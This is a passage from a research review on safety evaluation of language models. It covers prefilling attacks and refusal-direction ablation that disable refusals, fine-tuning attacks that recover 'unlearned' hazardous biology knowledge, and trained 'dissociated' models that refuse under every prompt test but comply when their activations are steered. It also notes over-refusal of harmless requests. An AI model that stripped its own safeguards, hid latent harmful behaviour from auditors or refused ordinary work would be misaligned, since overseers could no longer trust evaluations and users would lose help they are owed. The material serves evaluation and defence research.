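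*From Shallow to Deep* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) appears to show the opposite. Zhou, Song and colleagues trained a probe on Llama 2 7B Chat to tell harmful requests from safe ones at the end of the request, where it was over 98% accurate. When they began the reply with "Sure, here is" and applied the same probe to later tokens, its accuracy fell almost to chance. They conclude that the compliant wording overwrites the model's representation of the user's intent. But the probe could also have failed because the model encodes the same information differently at later tokens. Zhang and colleagues trained their probe on examples from many points in a reply and read the activations at the marker, so both sets of measurements could be right.

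Zhou and colleagues try to make the representation of intent last. They first train a new probe to give nearly the same output for a request whatever wording follows it, including a compliant opening or part of a harmful answer. They then use reinforcement learning on replies that have already begun badly. For each new token $t$, the probe compares the model's current state with the original harmful request, and the penalties add up:

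$$R = -\sum_t \max(0,\; s_t - \tau),$$

where $s_t$ is the similarity and $\tau$ a threshold. The sooner the model turns to a refusal, the smaller the total penalty. In principle, a model could also reduce the penalty by changing its activations so that the probe no longer detects the intent, while still giving the harmful answer. Tests of the actual replies suggest that this was not the main effect. For Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate of prefilled openings fell from 51% to zero.

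Llama 2 7B Chat trained with the same method gave harmful answers to only 1.8% of requests after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. If that holds up, one kind of training can improve both token depth and durability. But the harmful requests used in the training came from the benchmark that Qi and colleagues use to score such attacks, which may make the method look more effective than it is. A hundred examples is also a light attack, and Hossain and colleagues found that defences that survive light attacks can fail against stronger ones.

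*SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes use of shallowness instead of trying to remove it. If a few early tokens determine how a reply will go, a developer can put a safety decision there. The paper's models first write a short assessment of what the user wants, then a decision such as "comply" or "refuse", and then the reply. The researchers trained them on conversations in which an attacker spreads a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages. Across five sets of such conversations, the average share of safe replies rose from 59.9% to over 90% for Llama 3.1 8B. For Qwen3 8B, it rose from 46.1% to between 87.6% and 93.4%, depending on how the model was rewarded. The Llama model also refused 20% to 22% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, up from 10%.

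Most of the safety gain came from the decision itself. When Ma and colleagues kept the assessment but dropped the decision, safety against human-written attacks fell below that of the undefended model. The difference between the trained and untrained versions peaked near the decision and faded during the reply. The effect of training is therefore still concentrated in a short stretch of text, yet the model resists the black-box attacks the training was designed for. The tests replayed scripted attacks, and an attacker who adapts to the defence might do better. An attacker who can write the decision for the model might also do better, since overwriting it could make replies either safer or less safe.

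### The refusal direction

The best-known evidence on spread comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its activations at the tokens between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply. For a given layer and token position, the candidate direction is the difference between the two averages:

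$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t \in H} x(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S} x(t)$$

$H$ is the set of harmful instructions, $S$ the set of harmless ones, and $x(t)$ the activation vector for instruction $t$. Whatever the two sets share, such as being instructions in English, largely cancels out. The researchers then kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions with the least change to other behaviour.

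To remove the direction, they scaled $r$ to length 1, which gives $\hat{r}$, and subtracted from each activation its component along $\hat{r}$:

$$x' = x - (\hat{r}^{\mathsf T} x)\,\hat{r}$$

The product $\hat{r}^{\mathsf T} x$ measures how far $x$ extends along the direction. For example, if $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $x = (5, 0)$, the product is 3, so the new activation is $(5, 0) - 3 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, -2.4)$, whose product with $\hat{r}$ is zero. Everything at right angles to $\hat{r}$ stays the same. Arditi and colleagues removed this component at every layer and token so that later layers could not restore it. The refusal ablation in the Safety Gap Toolkit makes the change permanent with an equivalent edit to the weights.

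They tested the result on 100 harmful instructions, counting stock refusal phrases and using a separate model to judge whether the replies were unsafe. Removing the direction cut refusals and produced unsafe replies. Adding $r$ to the activations made models refuse harmless instructions. For example, one model declined to list the benefits of yoga because, it said, yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction hardly changed general ability. The largest Qwen model's score on a broad knowledge test went from 77.2% to 76.5%. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell consistently, perhaps because its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to what the models refuse.

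Removing the direction did not always work better than prompting. Llama 2 7B has a default system prompt that includes safety guidelines. With that prompt in place, the edited model complied with 22.6% of harmful requests on one benchmark, while the unedited model complied with 34.5% when each request had its own optimized GCG string. Without the system prompt, the edited model complied with 79.9%. The system prompt may have given the model another route to refusal. But Arditi and colleagues found that the prompt's wording alone did not explain the difference, and the Qwen models were not very sensitive to their system prompts.

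Prompts can also act on the refusal direction. In Qwen 1.8B, adding one adversarial string to harmful instructions suppressed the direction until the activations resembled those for harmless instructions, while random strings of the same length had little effect. This result comes from one string on one small model, but it shows how a black-box attack and a white-box intervention can exploit the same weakness.

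### Several directions, and harm without refusal

Refusal may use more than one direction, even though removing one is enough to disable it. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that cones of directions can control refusal. A cone is a continuous family of directions that spans several dimensions, and any direction in it can control refusal.

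*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals because a request is unsafe, beyond the model's ability or unclear. Each kind had its own direction, and the safety-related ones resembled one another more than they resembled the rest. Yet steering along any of these directions led to much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a shared core of internal features, plus features specific to each kind that shape the style of the refusal. Removing directions left several components of refusal in place. A shared core would explain why intervening on one well-chosen direction can weaken refusal so much even though refusal has a richer structure.

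It is also unclear what the original direction represents. Arditi and colleagues contrasted harmful instructions with harmless ones, and the models refused nearly all the harmful ones, so the difference could reflect harm, refusal or both. They acknowledge that the direction might stand for a concept such as "danger". *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the same subtraction on Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, but contrasts requests the model refused with requests it did not. This ties the direction more closely to refusal.

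In 2025, Zhao and colleagues separated recognising harm from refusing, as *Minionese* also recounts. They found a direction for harmfulness in the tokens of the instruction and another for refusal in the tokens after it, and changing each had different effects. Some jailbreaks suppressed refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. This is consistent with the refusals that Zhang and colleagues brought back in the middle of harmful replies. A model may stop refusing because recognising harm no longer leads it to refuse, even though it still recognises the harm.

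### Changes beyond refusal

*MENTIS* (Saha, Raina and colleagues, 2026) found that preference training, the stage in which a model learns from comparisons between answers, changed models' internal processing more on safe prompts than on unsafe ones. If safety training only attached a refusal to harmful requests, the change should be largest on those requests. The paper compared four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters before and after preference training, using a measure called torsion, which is how much a model's internal directions turn from one layer to the next. Torsion rose more on safe prompts in all four models. In Mistral 7B, for example, it rose by 0.0078 on safe prompts and 0.0045 on unsafe ones.

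These are small changes in a quantity that starts at about 0.97 to 0.99, and Saha and colleagues stress that they are correlations from a single benchmark. Preference training also teaches tone and helpfulness, so a change on safe prompts may have nothing to do with safety. The starting models had already been instruction-tuned and may have learned to refuse then. Saha and colleagues suggest that refusals follow a fairly fixed internal route, while helpful answers require broader adjustments. If so, their result is compatible with a compact refusal mechanism. It counts against the stronger claim that this training changes only refusal.

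Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) make a similar distinction in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies. They accept that removing a direction shows refusal to be a separable mechanism in the models tested, but not that all safety behaviour is a detachable filter. Their survey also covers problems such as flattering users and cheating on tests, about which experiments on refusal directions reveal little. They also warn against extending the findings of Qi and colleagues to all models. The later prefilling experiments covered newer models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss and Claude Sonnet 4, but they measured refusals and did not repeat the token-by-token comparison with base models.

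### Matching the intervention to the kind of depth

Each sense of depth needs its own test, and the tests require different levels of access.

| Property | Test | Sign of depth | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token depth | Begin replies with harmful openings of increasing length | The model still refuses after openings longer than any used in training | Black-box, if the interface allows prefilling |
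| Spread | Remove directions from the activations, one and then several | Refusal survives the loss of any single direction | White-box |
| Durability | Fine-tune on harmful examples and count the steps | Even the best attack found needs many steps | Grey-box or white-box |
| Removal | Fine-tune on part of a subject and test on the rest | Knowledge absent from the new training data does not return | Grey-box or white-box |

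Static tests can help an evaluator choose among these interventions. Comparing a chat model with its base model token by token shows where to begin a prefilling test, if the evaluator can get token probabilities from both. A probe can show that a model still represents a request as harmful after it has stopped refusing. In that case, the evaluator has reason to look for a broken link between that representation and refusal, as Zhang and colleagues did by inserting the marker and letting the model continue.

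Prefilling a response and removing a direction each act on a fairly specific part of the process. Fine-tuning can change the opening tokens, the refusal direction and the model's knowledge all at once, so a collapse after fine-tuning shows that the safety training was not durable without showing why. To narrow down the cause, an evaluator has to combine fine-tuning with another measurement. Qi and colleagues linked the collapse of Llama 2's safety training to the first few tokens by tracking the change at each position during fine-tuning, then showing that protecting those tokens prevented most of the damage.

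## Fine-tuning back knowledge that was trained away

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place. Unlearning is training meant to remove a body of knowledge while keeping the rest. If it works, fine-tuning should not bring the removed knowledge back. Che and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta. They applied eight unlearning methods to it and saved eight versions of the model at even intervals during each training run. Including one version published by another team, they had 65 models, all trained to unlearn hazardous biology.

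Each method used 1,600 passages of hazardous biology that the model should forget and up to 1,600 Wikipedia passages that it should retain. Gradient difference makes the model worse at predicting the hazardous passages. RMU scrambles the activations they produce. Representation rerouting, also called circuit breaking, pushes those activations at right angles to their original direction. ELM trains the model to write like someone who does not know the subject. TAR simulates a short fine-tuning attack at every training step and trains the model to withstand it.

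Che and colleagues then tried to recover the knowledge with five prompt attacks and six interventions. Three of the prompt attacks, including GCG, searched automatically for strings of tokens. In the fourth, a second language model proposed and revised the wording. The fifth was a handwritten introduction that presented the questions as part of an expert-checked answer key. Each prompt had to work on any question, so that a higher score would reflect knowledge rather than a prompt that forced one particular answer.

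Two of the interventions added a carefully chosen signal to the model's activations, and one deleted the 15% of weights that seemed to matter least. The other three were fine-tuning attacks, one using harmless Wikipedia text and two using biology papers. Of the two that used biology papers, one changed all the weights and the other used LoRA, a technique that takes less compute and trains only a small set of added weights.

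### The unlearning score

A model that answered everything with gibberish would pass a simple test of forgetting. Che and colleagues therefore subtract any loss of general ability from the loss of hazardous knowledge:

$$S = \frac{(H_0 - H_1) - (U_0 - U_1)}{H_0 - 0.25}$$

$H$ is accuracy on the WMDP biology questions and $U$ is general usefulness, with 0 marking the original model and 1 the unlearned one. Half of $U$ comes from a test of long written answers, which detects loss of fluency, and a quarter comes from each of two multiple-choice tests. The original model scores 0. Guessing among four options gives an accuracy of 0.25, so a score of 1 means the model does no better than chance on hazardous biology and has lost no general usefulness.

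For representation rerouting, $H$ fell from 0.70 to 0.26 while $U$ went from about 0.65 to 0.64, which gives a score of $(0.44 - 0.01)/0.45 \approx 0.96$. For TAR, $H$ fell almost as far, to 0.28, but $U$ dropped to about 0.27, so the score is only $(0.42 - 0.38)/0.45 \approx 0.09$. The score measures how well a model appears to have forgotten when asked the questions directly, without any attack.

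### The gap for each method

The table shows accuracy on the hazardous questions for the version from each method with the best unlearning score. The gap is the accuracy after the best intervention minus the accuracy after the best prompt attack, calculated from Che and colleagues' figures.

| Model | Untouched | Best prompt attack | Best intervention | Gap | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
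| Original Llama 3 8B | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.96 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.85 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.84 |
| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.78 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
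| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

The original model and the TAR model both have small gaps. None of the original's knowledge had been suppressed, so plain questions already drew it out. Its gap is slightly negative only because the interventions happened to do worse than a good prompt. Neither prompts nor interventions recovered much from the TAR model, but this result is less impressive because the model's fluency score had also fallen from 0.78 to 0.12. The loss of fluency isn't enough to explain TAR's resistance. Gradient difference damaged the model's writing just as badly, yet the best intervention still raised that model's accuracy to 0.67.

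The gap can also rank two methods in the wrong order. ELM's knowledge came back completely, to 0.71, while the model trained with representation rerouting reached only 0.66. Yet rerouting has the wider gap, which might suggest that it hid the knowledge less deeply. ELM's gap is narrower because prompts alone had already recovered 14 points, compared with 2 for the rerouted model. Among the six of eight methods that left the model able to write fluently, RMU kept the most knowledge out of reach of every attack, although three of the other five had higher unlearning scores.

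### How little fine-tuning it takes

Fine-tuning on biology papers was the most effective attack, recovering more than 30 points from every unlearning method that had left the model useful. Che and colleagues say their fine-tuning attacks took at most 16 training steps and 128 examples, but their list of settings also includes runs of 25 and 50 steps on 400 examples. The shortest attack, a single step on 64 passages, raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

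Those 64 passages came from a collection of ordinary biology papers that excludes hazardous topics. One small adjustment based on such papers could hardly have taught the model hazardous biology, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) provides similar evidence. Fine-tuning unlearned models on hazardous cybersecurity text restored their knowledge of hazardous biology, and the reverse worked too. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge.

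The attacks also took little compute. Each fine-tuning run used no more than a few dozen forward and backward passes, while a GCG search needed at least 5,120 forward passes. An auditor with access to the weights could run many fine-tuning tests with the compute needed for one prompt search.

Later methods slow the recovery without stopping it. In *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026), the LOCUS method limited accuracy on WMDP biology to 58.4% after 100 steps of LoRA fine-tuning, compared with 64.5% for a simpler method. The effect was larger in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), where a standard unlearned model answered 63% of the biology questions correctly after relearning from 60 hazardous examples, and one with the added defence answered 36%. But 60 examples is a light attack, and the defence might fail against a heavier one. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning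 Attacks* (2026) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning recovered more than 88% of the supposedly removed knowledge, and says the reasons for this weakness are still poorly understood.

Unlearning may be more useful to a developer that keeps control of the weights. None of the methods in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) withstood 200 steps of fine-tuning, but reapplying the same unlearning update afterwards restored part of its effect. A company that runs a fine-tuning service could reapply the update to every model its customers train, while someone who has downloaded the weights has no reason to do so.

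### Predicting prompt attacks from interventions

Customers of a closed model cannot fine-tune it unless the developer lets them, so these results matter for closed models only if we can also learn something about prompts from them. An auditor cannot know which prompts people will invent after release, so Che and colleagues asked whether interventions available today could help estimate how well those prompts would work.

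The results form a grid with a row for each of the 65 models, a column for each of the 11 attacks, and the rise in accuracy in each cell. Principal component analysis, which finds combinations of columns that vary together, showed that three such combinations captured 89% of the variation. If every attack exploited a different weakness, it would take about 11. Different attacks therefore seem to exploit related weaknesses, though the attacks that fine-tuned on biology followed a different pattern from the rest.

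Fine-tuning on biology worked best as a cautious upper estimate. The better of the two biology fine-tuning attacks did worse than the best prompt attack on only one of the 65 models, and worse than the UK AI Security Institute's private attack on only five. The private attack was the stricter test because only the authors at the institute knew how it worked.

A cautious estimate can be too high to be useful. For the rerouted model, fine-tuning gives 0.66, while the best prompt reached 0.28. A developer could fairly object that 0.66 is a poor measure of the risk from people who can only type questions. The auditor could reply that only five attacks were tried, so a better prompt might score above 0.28. We can't tell from this experiment how much of the gap a better prompt would close.

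Some gentler interventions better predicted which models would be vulnerable to prompt attacks. Prompt attacks tended to recover more knowledge from models where adding a signal to the activations, deleting weights or fine-tuning on harmless text also recovered more. For the institute's private attack, this relationship remained clear only for deleting weights and fine-tuning on harmless text.

In the most direct test of prediction, Che and colleagues fitted a linear formula that estimated the worst result any prompt attack would achieve on a model from the results of a few other attacks. They checked it on unlearning methods left out of the fitting. With four attacks as inputs, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 when all four were prompt attacks and 0.83 when the four could include interventions. The share of variation explained, which is the square of the correlation,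 rose from about 59% to 69%.

That is a modest improvement, and it applied only to the worst case. Interventions did not consistently help predict how well prompt attacks would do on average, and they poorly predicted results on a different biology test from the UK AI Security Institute. Che and colleagues argue that the experiment may understate the benefit of interventions, because the two strongest prompt attacks were closely related and each predicted the other well. A new attack might resemble the known prompts much less. That is plausible, but their data cannot show whether interventions would better predict the success of such an attack.

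All 65 models came from Llama 3 8B, and most were snapshots from the same eight training runs. Neighbouring snapshots resemble each other, so 64 successes out of 65 is much weaker evidence than it would be if the models were unrelated. Che and colleagues acknowledge that the points are not independent and do not treat their p-values as formal tests.

The refusal experiments used only nine models, again all based on Llama 3 8B. Fine-tuning beat the best of the five prompt attacks on eight of them. The exception was a model that its makers had trained to comply with everything. Three components explained 96% of the variation this time, but nine models leave little room for more complicated patterns. Interventions did not clearly correlate with the five prompt attacks. They did correlate with Cascade, a private attack from Haize Labs that works over several messages, but they usually did not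 exceed it. So fine-tuning does not always give a cautious estimate of what prompt attacks can achieve, because a strong attack over several messages can beat a short training run.

### Models that never learned the material

A model that has never learned the material is a reference point for these results. *Deep Ignorance* describes models with 6.9 billion parameters trained from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without hazardous biology. The researchers used a list of 6,178 technical terms to find suspect documents. The stricter filter dropped any document containing at least two of the terms, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version sent suspect documents from the final stage of training to a classifier, which restored many harmless ones. Filtering increased computation by less than 1%.

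Some WMDP biology questions can be answered by spotting the wrong options, so the test can overstate what a filtered model knows. On the full set, the strictly filtered model scored 40% and the unfiltered one 53%, while random guessing would score 25%. But always choosing the longest option scores 46%, and three other language models all got the same 405 of the 1,273 questions right when they saw only the options. When the researchers hid the list of options and compared the probability each model gave to each answer separately, the strictly filtered model fell to 24%, about the level of chance, and the unfiltered one scored 36%.

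The filtered models might also have scored low because they had seen too few multiple-choice questions. To check, the researchers trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 documents of such questions, after removing any that might teach hazardous biology. On questions without obvious shortcuts, both models gained only about 2 points, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain the difference.

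In the unlearning table, the unlearned Llama models scored between 0.24 and 0.32 before any attack, below the 0.40 of a model that was never trained on the subject. A model without the relevant knowledge can still rule out implausible answers, which the unlearned models apparently could not do. Some of the rerouted model's gain from 0.26 to 0.66 after fine-tuning may therefore have been recovered test-taking skill, but the rest is hard to explain without retained knowledge. TAR reached only 0.36 after the best attack, which is still below 0.40, so its score is not evidence that it retained any knowledge of hazardous biology. The comparison is rough because Llama 3 8B is stronger than the model that scored 0.40, and a filtered version of it might guess better.

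Filtering also held up better under fine-tuning. *Deep Ignorance* fine-tuned its models on hazardous biology papers for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, and reported more than ten times the resistance of the best methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text was a cleaner test because it teaches almost no hazardous biology. It quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. If harmless text restores an ability, the model very probably had it already. A model may still have the knowledge even if harmless text doesn't restore it, since unrelated text failed to restore knowledge in *Beyond Forgetting*.

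The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, so a lack of computing power would not stop a determined group. The researchers suggest that a lack of data might, since the WMDP collections cost over $200,000 to build and genuinely dangerous material would be harder to gather.

### Whether slow relearning shows ignorance

The amount of fine-tuning needed to restore a subject doesn't show how much of it was missing. Rosati and colleagues demonstrated on the *Deep Ignorance* models that rescaling some weights changes how fast a model learns without changing what it does. They also give a simple example of fast learning without prior knowledge. A model receives $x$, which is either 1 or −1, and should return $x$. Its output is $ax$, and $a$ starts at 0, so the model always returns 0, which gives no information about the right answer. One training step of the right size changes $a$ to 1,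 and the model then always answers correctly, because its structure made the answer very easy to learn even though it held no trace of it.

Slow relearning can come from active suppression as well as missing knowledge. In experiments by Glarou and Jaggi, suppressing medical knowledge during pre-training made models harder to teach medicine than filtering alone did. The difference grew with model size: the suppressed models needed about 3 times as many tokens at 113 million parameters and 20 times as many at 1 billion.

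The quality of the filter matters too. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, either by dropping whole documents or by hiding individual medical words and phrases. They measured success by how little computing power a model trained on unfiltered data would need to predict medical text equally well. For their largest model, this was about a thirtieth of the filtered model's computing power when they dropped documents, and less than a seven-thousandth when they hid words and phrases.

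The researchers then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it matched a model trained on unfiltered data. The model trained with hidden tokens needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as a model unlearned with RMU, while the model trained with documents removed needed only 1.5 times as many. Document filtering looks much less effective here than in *Deep Ignorance*. The two projects used different subjects, filters and measures of recovery, so their results do not directly conflict, but they suggest that filtering has no fixed advantage over unlearning.

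A model may need to understand a subject to refuse questions about it, and filtering could remove that understanding. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model with hidden tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more of the other questions. The model trained without medical documents did worse, refusing ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones. These results suggest that a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject it knows little about, at least when the filter is precise.

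Filters also make mistakes. According to *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), one existing filter caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. Developers can instead steer what a model learns from hazardous text into a chosen set of weights during training, then delete those weights. This can work even if they have labelled only about half of the hazardous examples, because the unlabelled ones tend to affect the same weights.

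Even a perfect filter would remove only what a model remembers. *Deep Ignorance* tested models on 1,000 questions that they could answer from the summary of a biology paper. Filtered models did well when given the summary, so giving one a search tool may restore some of the danger without changing its weights. Circuit breaking interfered with this kind of reading, and combining it with filtering protected better than either alone. No combination withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the summary with the questions.

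Filtering also seems less effective at limiting what a model is willing to do. The same team attacked a small model that others had trained on data without toxic and harmful text. It resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than an unfiltered model, and it complied more often than that model when prompts contained examples of compliance. The team suspects that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or eagerness to comply, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. They tested this only on models with 1.7 billion parameters, so it remains a hypothesis.

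### Worst-case fine-tuning before release

Developers can run these attacks themselves before they publish a model's weights. Che and colleagues note that Meta's reported safety testing of Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not include attacks on the models' internals. OpenAI did include them in August 2025, before releasing its open model gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not train such a model from scratch.

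The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced refusals to nearly 0% while largely preserving its abilities. For biology, they also trained it to search the web and solve specialist problems, including finding errors they had planted in laboratory instructions. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles.

In the biology tests, the size of the gap depended heavily on the choice of test. On a set of long written questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused every one, while the fine-tuned model scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. Most of the other biology tests used harmless questions that the released model would answer, so there was far less suppressed ability to reveal. The fine-tuned model still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory instructions. Wallace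 and colleagues attribute most of the overall improvement to removing refusals and adding web search. Web search gives the model new information, so the improvement doesn't measure only what safety training had hidden.

In cybersecurity there was almost no gap. The released model never refused the test problems, and fine-tuning raised its score on professional-level puzzles by less than the margin of error. In simulated networks, where a model has to chain several steps, every version scored zero unless it received hints. The model failed mainly for general reasons, such as managing time badly and abandoning good approaches too early, and a short round of specialist training did not fix these problems.

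To judge whether these results were acceptable, the team compared the fine-tuned model with others. It did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on every internal biology test but one, where it was one point ahead. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, an open model, with web search. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached the "High" level of risk in either field. Wallace and colleagues say the findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

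The comparison with open models probably made gpt-oss look relatively more dangerous than it was, because the team did not fine-tune the other models in the same way. Other choices could have made it look safer: the training sets were small, the tools were basic, and the team did not try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pre-training. The effect of that last omission is hard to judge. OpenAI had roughly halved the text from several biology datasets, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without that reduction. This might mean that restoring the text would help an attacker very little. It might also mean that halving a subject's share of the training data, unlike removing it, does little to keep a model from learning it.

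## Models that pass every prompt test and fail under intervention

Jiang and colleagues trained dissociated versions of Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B to check whether ordinary safety tests can show how easily a model can be made to comply with harmful requests. The dissociated Gemma refused such requests until a small intervention at one middle layer made it comply.

They use "audit gap" for the difference between the safety that static tests can certify and the weakness that only an intervention reveals. This differs slightly from the gap between black-box and white-box elicitation, because a probe requires white-box access but is still a static test, so it falls on the same side of the audit gap as ordinary prompting. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) use the same phrase in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* for the difference between the access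 that safety rules presume and the access that independent auditors have.

### Building a dissociated model

Before training, Jiang and colleagues calculated their steering vector, which points from the ordinary model towards an openly harmful copy, and they never updated it. They then trained each model on 4,000 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a compliant answer, running the model both with and without the vector. The training rewarded compliance when the vector was applied and refusal when it was not. Without the vector, it also penalised any move away from the original model's token probabilities. A weaker term in the training objective pulled the middle layers' activations towards those of the harmful copy even when the vector was absent. They also mixed in 1,000 harmless prompts with the original model's answers to keep everyday behaviour the same.

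The version kept from each training run was the one whose compliance rose most when the vector was added, among those that still refused nearly as often as the original. Compliance rose by 92 percentage points for Gemma, 91 for Llama and 79.5 for Qwen.

The activations suggest how the finished models work. The researchers placed each model's activations at the end of a harmful request on a scale from 0, the ordinary model's average, to 1, the harmful copy's average. At the middle layer, the dissociated models averaged 0.98 or 0.99, even on requests they went on to refuse. By the last layer, the averages fell to 0.10 for Gemma, 0.41 for Llama and 0.14 for Qwen. Adding the vector at the middle layer prevented much of this drop, leaving last-layer averages of 0.52, 0.92 and 0.90. Adding a random vector of the same size made almost no difference. These averages come from only 24 requests.

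In another experiment, the researchers copied the dissociated model's middle-layer activations into the ordinary model without adding the vector. Given 60 harmful requests, the ordinary model then complied with 17% for Gemma, 55% for Llama and 43% for Qwen. When they copied in its own activations instead, the rates were 0%, 2% and 13%. So the middle-layer state alone can produce harmful answers at least some of the time. The dissociated model's later layers have presumably learned to turn that state back into a refusal, which the ordinary model's later layers never had to do.

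### Tests that only observe

Jiang and colleagues first tested the original and dissociated versions of each model using only prompts. Every model answered at least 96% of 25 harmless prompts. On 60 direct harmful requests, the dissociated versions complied with 0% (Gemma), 0% (Llama) and 5% (Qwen), compared with 0%, 1.7% and 13.3% for the originals. An auditor relying on these results would slightly prefer the dissociated models.

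Fifteen simple jailbreaks, such as calling the request academic research, gave more mixed results. The dissociated Llama gave in to five and the original to none. The dissociated Gemma gave in to none and the original to one, while the dissociated Qwen gave in to four and the original to three. The researchers attributed the differences to chance because they point in different directions and a paired test on Llama gave a p-value of 0.0625. However, that test counts only the prompts on which the two models differ. With five such prompts, its lowest possible p-value is 0.0625, so it could not have reached the usual threshold of 0.05. For Llama, the claim that prompting cannot distinguish the two versions is based on very few prompts.

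The other static test was a linear probe that read the activations at the answer tokens. Its scores for compliant answers and refusals were almost as far apart as the scale allows, but this gap differed by at most 0.002 between the two versions of any model, so the probe did not predict failure under intervention.

This is weaker evidence against probes in general than it may seem. Refusals and compliant answers are very different texts, so a probe that reads them can succeed without detecting what the model would do under pressure. The probe also did not use activations from the end of the request, where the dissociated models were close to the harmful copy. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that a static auditor would lack the scale that exposes the shift, because building it requires a harmful copy of the model. An auditor who has the original model could make such a copy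 and still only read activations from the model under test.

A probe's result can depend on the token at which it is applied. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examines 138 versions of eight chat models, each fine-tuned on harmless data. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests had risen by at least 10 points. The researchers trained probes on the original models to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the two groups stayed as far apart as before, even in a model that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests. At the last token before the answer begins, the separation in those 84 versions fell to a median of 38% of its original size, compared with 87% in the rest.

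An auditor who probed only the earlier position would have found nothing wrong with any of the 138 models, while a probe at the later position closely tracked the loss of refusals. But the models Cao and colleagues studied had also become visibly more compliant, so plain requests would have exposed them too. Nobody has shown that a probe at the later position would catch a dissociated model, which still refuses.

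Comparing a finetuned model with its original could also help. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes experiments on 33 model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known flaw or quirk so that they can test detection methods. Researchers average the difference between the two models' activations over the first few tokens of unrelated web text, then translate that average into words and also use it as a steering vector. An AI agent given the results identified the broad purpose of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models.

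The steering step makes this more than a static test, but Jiang and colleagues did not try it. It might fail on their dissociated models, because mixing unrelated text into the training removed most of the trace, and these models' training included harmless prompts. The auditor would also need the original model, which only the developer can provide if the system is closed.

### The Latent Vulnerability Score

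To measure how easily a model gives way, Jiang and colleagues define the Latent Vulnerability Score (LVS). It divides the safety lost after a change to the activations by the logarithm of the size of the change:

$$\mathrm{LVS} = \frac{\max(0,\; S(y) - S(y'))}{\log(1 + \lVert\delta\rVert) + \xi}$$

Here $\delta$ is the change, and $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The model's answer is $y$ without the change and $y'$ with it, and $S$ is a harmlessness rating from a separate model. The constant $\xi$, set to 0.0001, prevents division by zero. If the change makes an answer safer, the score is zero. The researchers calculate the score for each request and take the median.

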